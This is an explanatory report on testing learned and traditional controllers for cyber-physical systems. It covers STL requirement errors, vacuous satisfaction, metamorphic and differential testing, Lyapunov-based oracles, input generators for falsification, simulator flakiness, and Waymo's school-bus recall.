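### How the verdict depends on the formula

Whether the fuel controller passes a test can depend heavily on how far the air-to-fuel ratio may deviate from its reference value. Song and colleagues allowed a deviation of 0.2 in 2022, while the competition requirements that Yusuf and Gaaloul used allowed 0.008 or 0.007. A petrol engine typically aims for about 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel. With that reference, a limit of 0.2 permits any ratio from about 11.8 to 17.6, while a limit of 0.008 permits only about 14.58 to 14.82.

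The time windows differ too. The 2022 requirement covers the first 30 seconds and the competition's covers seconds 11 to 50, so neither is stricter in every case. The table gives the verdicts on three runs in which the deviation is close to zero except at the moment shown.

| Deviation | At most 0.2, seconds 0 to 30 | Below 0.008, seconds 11 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 at second 15 | Satisfied | Violated |
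| 0.25 at second 5 | Violated | Satisfied |
| 0.05 at second 40 | Satisfied | Violated |

Examining the network wouldn't settle which limit is right, since that depends on what the engine has to achieve.

A formula also determines whether a brief lapse counts as a violation. The traditional steam condenser controller's brief overshoot counted because an "always" statement allows no lapses. One of the wind turbine requirements that Yusuf and Gaaloul used allows the blade angle to differ from its target by more than 1.6 degrees, but for no longer than five seconds at a time. If the condenser requirement had the same form, a momentary overshoot would be allowed.

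The verdict also depends on the time limit. The transmission run that peaks at 119.6 within the 20-second window passes, but it would be a counterexample if the window were slightly longer, because the car exceeds 120 just afterwards.

Whether the verdict is wrong depends on what the engineer wanted. If the requirement is meant to limit how quickly the car gains speed, the run is acceptable. If the car should never exceed 120, the run is dangerous even though it satisfies the formula. The robustness score of +0.42 shows that the speed came close to the limit, but it does not cover anything after the twentieth second.

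### Can people tell whether a formula is right?

Engineers can review a formula before using it, and researchers often describe formal specifications as easy for people to interpret. When Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) looked for evidence of this, they found 25 papers on temporal logic that made the claim, but none that had tested it on people other than its own authors.

They then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work with formal logic. Participants saw 30 cases each from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case gave a starting position and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game for blue, whether the specification allowed blue to lose, or whether it was impossible to satisfy.

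On average they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have got about 15 right.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of those that allowed a loss. In testing, an engineer who made this mistake would approve a formula that lets harmful behaviour pass. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

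People who knew more about formal methods did better, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28. Siu and colleagues presented specifications as plain formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference. Neither did the formula's length or nesting depth.

The result may overstate the problem for control engineers. Only 13 of the 62 participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, and most had just learned the notation. An engineer who checks that a car keeps its distance also has a simpler task than someone who must think through every plan in a game. But specialists make mistakes too. Siu and colleagues cite studies in which students and researchers who knew a related logic made many errors when translating English into formulas, although they usually did well when translating formulas into English.

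Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example of such an error. They asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalise this requirement: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the car's speed goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. One participant with a background in logic wrote

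eventually[0, 30] (if speed > 100, then always[0, 20] (speed > 100))

This formula is true of every possible run. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the statement in brackets is true and the formula is satisfied. Otherwise, the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, so the statement is true at the start of the run because the speed stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds, and the formula is again satisfied.

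The correct version has "and" in place of "if ... then". For a parked car, the correct formula gives a robustness score of −100, and the participant's formula gives +100. A search for violations of the participant's formula would find none in any controller, and the falsification rate of zero would look like evidence of safety.

### Requirements that pass because nothing happened

A correct formula can still test nothing in a particular run. Many requirements have a trigger and a response, such as "whenever a request arrives, an acknowledgement follows". A run in which no request arrives satisfies this requirement, even if the system would never have acknowledged one. Logicians call this *vacuous satisfaction*. The fourth-gear requirement that Ernst and colleagues tested can also be satisfied vacuously.

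One of the competition's fuel requirements applies only when the throttle angle jumps from below 8.8 to above 40 degrees, or back, within 0.05 seconds. From one to five seconds after the jump, the deviation must stay below 0.008. If a tool chooses throttle values five seconds apart and joins them with straight lines, even a rise from 0 to 60 degrees changes the throttle by only 0.6 degrees in 0.05 seconds. The required jump can then never occur, so every run passes whatever the fuel controller does.

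Dokhanchi and colleagues built a program that checks for these problems before any testing. It looks for formulas that are always true or can never be true, parts of an "and" that add nothing, and parts that have no effect on whether the formula is satisfied. The program has to account for how conditions depend on one another. For example, a speed above 100 is always also above 80, and a check that treated these as unrelated conditions could miss an error.

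A second check finds the recorded runs that satisfied the requirement vacuously. This matters in falsification because a tool might use its whole budget on such runs. If the trigger occurred in only 3 of 300 simulations, only those 3 tested the response.

These checks find logical errors, but they can't detect a wrong number, because a formula with a limit of 0.2 is still consistent even if the engineer needed 0.008.

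### Comparing one run with another

Testers who can't fully specify correct behaviour can sometimes specify how two runs should be related. This is called *metamorphic testing*, and the rule that relates the runs is a *metamorphic relation*. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) explains it with a program that computes factorials. If the program outputs r for n, it should output r × (n + 1) for n + 1. A tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either factorial.

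For a learned controller, a useful relation is that making a task easier should not turn success into failure. Eniser and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to test controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In the cruise control system, a tester could apply it as follows:

1. Simulate a run in which the ego car starts 40 metres behind the lead car. Suppose it always keeps at least 3 metres more than the safe distance.
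2. Simulate the run again with a starting gap of 50 metres. The starting speeds and the lead car's movements stay the same.
3. If the ego car now comes too close, report an error.

The error is real because the controller could have repeated its commands from the first run. The ego car would then have been 10 metres further back at every moment, with at least 13 metres to spare. A controller might still fail the second run, for example because the larger gap leads it to accelerate for longer and then brake too late.

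Other relations concern single commands. For example, if the gap is smaller and both speeds are unchanged, the controller should not accelerate harder. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* describes relations of this type, between the states a controller receives and the actions it outputs. Checking these relations takes little compute because it doesn't require simulating the plant. But breaking one may be harmless, since a command that is briefly 0.01 metres per second squared too high makes no practical difference.

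The main weakness of metamorphic testing is that a bad controller can satisfy the relations. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing learned controllers, describes the relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, a cruise controller that always hits the lead car satisfies a relation that only forbids a success from turning into a failure. Each test also needs at least two simulations, and testers have to come up with the relations. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026), which concerns robots that act on camera images and written instructions, describes general patterns that help testers find suitable relations.

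Some metamorphic relations come from control theory. In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output, so a drone that has to climb twice as far should trace a path of the same shape at twice the height. Mandrioli and colleagues describe each test by a shape, an amplitude and a time scale, and derive such relations from these. When a traditional controller breaks a relation, the test has probably exceeded the controller's design scope, for example because the motors reached full power. The same result is less informative for a neural network, because nobody designed the network to respond linearly.

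### Comparing one controller with another

Testers can also use *differential testing*, which means running two controllers on the same input and investigating where they disagree. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists this method as a source of test oracles, along with metamorphic testing and explicit safety properties. Differential testing suits engineers who replace a traditional controller with a learned one, because they already have the old controller to compare against.

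A disagreement between controllers doesn't show which one is wrong. For example, a tester who treated the traditional steam condenser controller as correct would report the steadier learned ones as faulty.

The comparison is more informative when the tester also has a safety requirement. If the learned controller violates it and the traditional one doesn't, the tester knows that the violation was avoidable. In their random tests, Song and colleagues gave a system's different controllers the same inputs. In all nine systems, at least one controller met the hard safety requirement in every test, so any violation by another controller for the same system was avoidable.

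If both controllers violate the requirement, the comparison settles nothing. They may share a weakness, or the situation may have been hopeless.

### Predicting what a healthy system would do

An oracle can also be a model that predicts the system's next movements. If the system departs sharply from the prediction, the oracle reports a fault. Shiyu Zhang tested two such oracles on a simulated drone that ran ArduCopter, a widely used open-source flight program. One fits an equation to the drone's recent flight path and extrapolates from it. The other is a transformer, a type of neural network, which Zhang trained on 3,000 flights by a released version of ArduCopter.

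The test used 37 faulty versions of ArduCopter, 27 with one planted fault and 10 with three. In the versions with one fault, the equation raised fewer false alarms (by 0.98 standard deviations) and the transformer missed fewer faulty runs (by 0.91). Both differences were large, but the two oracles led to similar results when engineers used their verdicts to find the faulty code.

Both methods have drawbacks for learned controllers. The equation helps detect sudden jitters, but it can miss a cruise controller that drifts smoothly and predictably into the safe distance. The transformer needs flights from an earlier version that engineers already trust, and a newly trained network has no earlier version. If the tester uses the old traditional controller instead, they face the same difficulty as in differential testing.

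### An oracle based on falling energy

Control theory offers a more precise standard for systems that should settle at a target. A *Lyapunov function* gives every state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If this number falls at every step, the system settles at the target.

Suppose the state is a number x, the target is 0, and the next state is x + u, where u is the controller's command. With u = −0.5x, each step halves x, so x² falls from 4 to 1 when x goes from 2 to 1. A faulty controller that outputs u = 0.1x would move the state from 2 to 2.2 and raise x² to 4.84, so one step is enough to expose the fault.

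Shiyu Zhang used this idea to test the software that trains controllers:

1. Generate 20 random linear systems for which a good controller and a Lyapunov function are known.
2. Train a controller for each system with the software under test. The reward is higher when the value of the Lyapunov function is lower.
3. Start each controller from 800 random states and count how often its first command lowers the function.
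4. Label the software as faulty if too few controllers lower it often enough.

He applied this to 112 programs, half of which had a fault. For comparison, three people with computing degrees judged recordings of trained controllers on two standard tasks. A controller had to lower the function from all 800 states under the strict setting in the table, and from 95 per cent of them under the lenient one. Three quarters of the controllers had to pass under either setting.

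| Oracle | Faulty programs missed (of 56) | Correct programs flagged (of 56) |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov, strict | 11 | 15 |
| Lyapunov, lenient | 22 | 0 |
| Human panel | 18 | 38 |

In the thesis, the strict setting has the best overall score, but its results vary sharply between training algorithms. All 15 false alarms came from programs for TD3. The oracle labelled every TD3 program as faulty, so its verdicts could not distinguish the faulty ones from the correct ones. On the programs for A2C and PPO, it raised no false alarms and missed 11 of the 41 faulty ones.

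The false alarms are also less independent than they seem, because the 56 correct programs were three published programs plus copies with harmless changes, such as added instructions that do nothing. The 15 false alarms are therefore closer to one mistake repeated 15 times. The lenient setting raised no false alarms, but that result is evidence about only three distinct programs.

The human panel judged 56 of the 112 programs correctly, no better than chance. The rules of the test partly explain this. Each program had six recordings, and one recording judged abnormal was enough to label the program faulty. If people wrongly rejected 17 per cent of normal recordings, they would flag about 67 per cent of correct programs, close to the 68 per cent in the experiment.

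An earlier oracle in the thesis did worse. It rewarded the training software for teaching a controller randomly chosen responses to a few states, then checked whether the controller's responses moved closer to the chosen ones during training. In 61 tests, it missed 43 of 56 faults, while a panel of five people missed 25. It raised no false alarms, but only five of the tests used correct software.

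These figures measure how well an oracle judges the training software, not a finished controller. Fault-free training software can still produce a dangerous cruise controller if the reward allows it. An engineer could check the finished controller against a Lyapunov function, but these functions are often hard to find for nonlinear plants. A falling value of the function also shows only that the system is settling, and a car can settle at the right distance after first coming too close.

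### Could any controller have avoided the failure?

A violation doesn't always mean that the controller made a mistake. Suppose the ego car travels at 30 metres per second and can slow down by at most 6 metres per second every second. It needs 30² / (2 × 6), or 75 metres, to stop. If a stationary car appears 60 metres ahead, no controller can avoid a crash, but if it appears 90 metres ahead, a crash is the controller's fault.

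Falsification tools don't distinguish violations that the controller could have avoided from those that no controller could, because the robustness score is negative in both cases. The search may even favour unavoidable violations, since they tend to have very low scores. A high falsification rate can therefore mean that the permitted inputs are unreasonable, for example because the lead car is allowed to brake much harder than the ego car can.

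To decide exactly whether a failure was avoidable, a tester would have to search through everything the controller could have done. Even if each of the 500 commands in a cruise control run could only be brake, coast or accelerate, there would be about 10^238 possible sequences.

Testers can often get an answer with much less computation by looking for one response that works. They can replay the failing input with the traditional controller, with a differently trained network, or with full braking. Each replay takes one simulation, so ten replays add little to a search that has already used up to 300, as long as the tester replays only the counterexamples. Success on a harder task gives the same kind of proof, because the commands used there would also have worked on the easier task.

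One successful replay proves that the failure was avoidable. If ten replays fail, an untried command might still have prevented the failure. To prove that it was unavoidable, the tester needs an argument from physics, like the stopping distance above, or a calculation that covers every possible command.

The tester can also use replays to find when the mistake happened. The tester restarts the failed run from an earlier moment and applies full braking from then on. If this prevents the violation, the tester tries a later moment, and otherwise an earlier one. If braking sooner never makes things worse, about nine simulations are enough to find the last of the 500 commands at which braking would still have prevented the violation. The controller's error usually occurs at or before that point, which may be several seconds before the violation.

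Unavoidable failures still matter to engineers, even though retraining the network won't remove them. In Mandrioli and colleagues' tests on a drone, an electric motor and an aircraft, actuators such as the drone's motors were at their limits for between 0 and 95 per cent of a run. An engineer who finds that a drone fails only when its motors are already at full power can fit stronger motors, restrict the routes it may fly, or add a fallback for such situations.

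## Which failures can the tests not express or reproduce?

Even with a correct formula and a good search algorithm, a tool will miss a violation if it can't create the situation that causes it. The user limits the possible situations in advance by choosing which inputs may vary, how a list of numbers becomes a signal, and which simulation model to run, and running more simulations does not remove these limits.

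### Control points

In the transmission example of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, the seven throttle values are *control points* set about 8.3 seconds apart, from 0 to 50 seconds. Between each pair of neighboring points, the signal follows a smooth curve that stays between their values.

Suppose a fault appears only when the driver presses the throttle fully for two seconds and then releases it. The closest input the tool can generate has one control point at 100 and both neighbours at 0. The throttle then takes 8.3 seconds to rise and 8.3 seconds to fall, and stays above 50 for about 8.3 seconds. No choice of the seven numbers gives a two-second pulse, so neither random testing nor any search algorithm can find this fault.

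Adding control points makes shorter pulses possible. With straight lines between the points, a pulse that rises and falls within two seconds needs points one second apart, or 51 for the throttle alone. If each point could take ten values, the number of possible throttle signals would grow from 10^7 to 10^51.

The tool can also generate signals with the *pulse generator* described in *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification* (Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues, 2024), which has five parameters: the period, the width of each pulse, the initial delay, and the low and high values. In a 50-second run, a period of 50 seconds, a width of 4 per cent of the period and a delay of 20 seconds give a single two-second pulse. Other settings give constant signals, steps or rapid switching. But all pulses in a run have the same width and height, so the generator can't produce a short pulse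 followed by a long one.

### Comparing input generators

Ramezani and colleagues tested several generators on 44 specifications, most of them from the ARCH-COMP competition. They ran each search five times, with up to 1,000 simulations per run. Besides pulses, they tried sine waves and *piecewise* signals made of two or three segments whose lengths the search can change.

The table shows the number of specifications for which the search algorithm TuRBO found at least one violation, with the number of successful runs out of 220 in brackets. TuRBO chooses new inputs using statistical models of the earlier scores. A piecewise signal with only one parameter is constant throughout the run.

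| Input signal | One parameter | Three parameters | Five parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulses | 33 (165) | 43 (214) | 44 (209) |
| Sine waves | 29 (125) | 36 (175) | 40 (196) |
| Piecewise, constant segments | 29 (142) | 42 (205) | 42 (208) |
| Piecewise, straight lines | 29 (142) | 36 (180) | 42 (203) |

Every generator did better with three parameters than with one. With five parameters instead of three, the pulse generator violated one more specification but succeeded in five fewer runs overall.

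Letting more parameters vary made the search less reliable for one requirement on the five cars driving in a line. When only the pulse width could vary, all four search algorithms in the study found a violation in every run. When all five parameters could vary, two of the algorithms never found one, and TuRBO found one in three of five runs. The extra parameters should only add possible signals, so violating inputs probably still existed but were harder to find. Extra parameters helped, however, with a transmission requirement that fails only when the gears follow a particular timed sequence. Pulses with one or three parameters never violated it, but TuRBO found a violation in every run when all five could vary.

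The steam condenser is the most relevant case because its controller is a recurrent network. With three-parameter pulses, TuRBO found a violation of the condenser's requirement in all five runs. With sine waves and piecewise signals, 200 searches by the four algorithms found none. The known counterexample, which Yaghoubi and Fainekos found with their gradient-based method, switches repeatedly between the lowest and highest permitted values. A piecewise signal with at most three segments can't switch that often.

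This is good evidence that the form of the input can hide a violation in a learned controller. It is weaker evidence that pulses are a good general choice, because the researchers got the idea for the pulse generator from that counterexample. Even with pulses, two of the four algorithms never violated the condenser requirement.

An engineer can't choose a generator by its coverage alone. Sine waves covered the possible values, times and frequencies best but had the fewest successful runs in the table. Ramezani and colleagues suggest that sine waves are too regular, whereas violating inputs often contain sudden jumps.

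### Inputs that react to the system

A signal fixed in advance can't respond to what the system does. Suppose the ego car brakes too late whenever another driver cuts in just as the gap reaches 15 metres. With a fixed signal, the tool finds this failure only if it happens to schedule the cut-in for that moment. A rule such as "cut in when the gap reaches 15 metres" times the cut-in correctly in every run.

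In a perfectly repeatable simulator, a tester could reproduce a violation by recording everything the other driver did and replaying it as a fixed signal. But the recording may contain hundreds of commands, too many for an ordinary search to find from scratch.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to drive an attacking car. At each step, the network receives 346 numbers, mostly from simulated laser scanners, and outputs acceleration and steering. It earns rewards for moving forward and for speed, plus a final reward that depends on whether the attack succeeded. To succeed, it must make two of the other vehicles come too close to each other while staying safe itself, so it can't just ram another car.

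The vehicles under attack used adaptive cruise control with a conventional lane-change rule, so the learned part was in the test, not the controller. Chang and colleagues compared their method with the *cross-entropy method*, which draws the settings of a scripted manoeuvre at random and gradually favours those that worked well. The table shows the average number of counterexamples per 1,000 samples.

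| Scenario | Learned driver | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| Line of cars in one lane | 104 | 528 |
| Road with several lanes | 155 | 118 |

In a single lane, the learned driver did much worse than the cross-entropy method, probably because the script already contained most of the useful manoeuvres. With several lanes, the learned driver found about a third more counterexamples per simulation, but each simulation took 7.2 seconds, compared with 2.2 for the cross-entropy method. At those speeds, the cross-entropy method would find about 193 counterexamples an hour and the learned driver about 77.

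Chang and colleagues also describe the learned driver's counterexamples as more realistic, because its driving was closer to that of a driver not trying to cause a crash. This advantage is uncertain because the difference in realism was smaller than the variation between repeated experiments. A learned driver can be useful when nobody knows which manoeuvre to script, but these results don't support using it everywhere.

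### Changes to the plant

A tool that varies only the input signals treats the plant as fixed. A real car gains weight when passengers get in, its brakes wear, and its tyres grip less in rain.

The car that needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second stops in time if its cruise controller starts braking 80 metres before a stationary car. With brakes 10 per cent weaker, it needs 83 metres and crashes. If the model always assumes full braking strength, every simulation of this situation passes.

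Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) search over such changes in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*. They define a controller's *tolerance* by how well it can satisfy an STL requirement when the system deviates from its designers' assumptions, and their tool looks for small deviations that cause a violation. In the braking example, any loss of braking strength above about 6 per cent causes a crash. An engineer can learn much more from that threshold than from a crash with no brakes at all.

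They report that their two-layer search finds small deviations effectively. The tester still has to choose which properties of the plant may change, and a search over mass and brake strength won't reveal a failure that depends on a delayed sensor reading.

When a car's controller uses cameras or laser scanners, a tester can't choose the sensor readings freely, because they depend on where the car has driven. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* therefore treats the whole environment as the input, meaning everything outside the system that can affect the run. Its search makes a local change, such as moving one obstacle, and simulates again only the part of the run that the change affects. In an experiment with a neural network that steers a car around obstacles, this method did better than the alternatives. But it can't build a situation with a kind of object that is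 missing from the description of the environment.

### Testing the network on recorded data

Engineers can avoid most of the simulation work by testing a network on its own, which is called *offline testing*. They run it on recorded data, such as images from a car's camera, and compare its commands with the correct ones. In *online testing*, the network controls the car in a closed loop, so each command affects the next image.

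Steering errors cannot build up in an offline test. If the network steers slightly too far left, the next recorded image still comes from the original drive, with the car in the middle of the lane. Suppose one network steers 2 degrees too far left and 2 degrees too far right on alternate images, while another steers 2 degrees too far left on every image. Both have an average absolute error of 2 degrees. In a closed loop, the first network's errors largely cancel out, but the second network's car drifts towards the edge of the lane. Whether it recovers depends on how the network responds to images taken near the edge, and recordings of good driving contain few of them.

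*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes an early experiment on this difference that used 50 random driving scenarios in varied weather. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the online test if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane's centre. Both networks in the example above would pass the offline test.

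Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* that offline testing missed many of the safety violations that online testing revealed. However, large offline errors always led to severe violations online. An engineer can therefore reject a network with large offline errors without simulating it, but a network with small errors still needs online tests.

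The study was about networks that steer using camera images. Offline testing is harder to apply to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, because they usually have no list of correct commands.

### When the same test passes and fails

Online testing depends on the simulator, and some simulators give different results when a tester repeats a test. Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it can pass on one run and fail on another with nothing changed.

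Measured rates of flakiness vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 per cent of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, were potentially flaky. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), which summarises their study, the causes included bugs and the rendering software. The two rates come from different tests, so they don't show that simulators have become less reliable.

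*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds two more causes: the physics calculations, and tasks that run at the same time. The study concerns *delta debugging*, which simplifies a failing test by removing parts of it and checking whether it still fails. If a flaky simulator lets the test pass by chance after an irrelevant part is removed, the method keeps that part as if it were necessary.

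Falsification has a similar problem because tools normally simulate each input once. Suppose an input causes a violation in 30 per cent of its runs. A search that reaches this input still has a 70 per cent chance of missing the violation. Running each input five times reduces that chance to 17 per cent, but 300 simulations then cover only 60 inputs. Flakiness also makes the robustness score less useful for guiding the search. If the score varies by 0.5 metres between identical runs, the search can't reliably detect an improvement of 0.2 metres.

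*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test on more than one simulator and searching for failures they agree on. This should filter out failures caused by a quirk of one simulator, but it could also discard a real failure that only the more accurate simulator reproduces. Two simulators can also agree because they make the same simplification.

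Repeating a simulated test or running it in a second simulator cannot show how a real vehicle would behave. *SensoDat* (2024), a paper presenting a dataset from simulated self-driving cars, notes that drones have behaved differently in reality than in simulated tests, and differently from one simulation to the next.

Flakiness probably explains few of the misses in the 2022 benchmark of learned controllers. The benchmark's systems are Simulink models, which normally produce the same output for the same input. Flakiness matters more for controllers that use camera images, because their simulators have to render a scene at every step.

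### Driverless taxis and school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis have broken an unusually clear rule on public roads. In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while its stop arm was still out.

Waymo explained the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software already had features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus, so the car moved off to get out of the bus's way.

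Waymo detected the first known case on 22 September while monitoring cars on the road. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault. After validation that it described as successful, it installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall in December.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, some of them after the update meant to fix the problem. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo also met with the district to review data on the buses' light patterns.

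The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on 12 January. A car with an automated driving system stopped for a bus and sent a message asking a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

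The immediate cause here was different from the one in the recall filing, so tests of the November fix could have been accurate about the original fault and still missed this failure. A simulation in which remote assistants always answer correctly could not reproduce it. It is not known whether Waymo tested under that assumption, and the NTSB is still investigating the probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that most incidents came after the remedy date. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

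Much less is known about why testing before the August release did not prevent the original fault. Waymo's recall filing explains what the software did wrong, but does not describe the tests Waymo ran beforehand. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December 2025, asked Waymo for every test and simulation related to this behaviour, with the results. Waymo doesn't appear to have published an answer. Its tests may have left out the situation, simulated it inaccurately, or revealed the fault without anyone recognising it. The filing also does not say whether the new prediction method used a neural network, so the case can't show that learned software made the fault harder to find.
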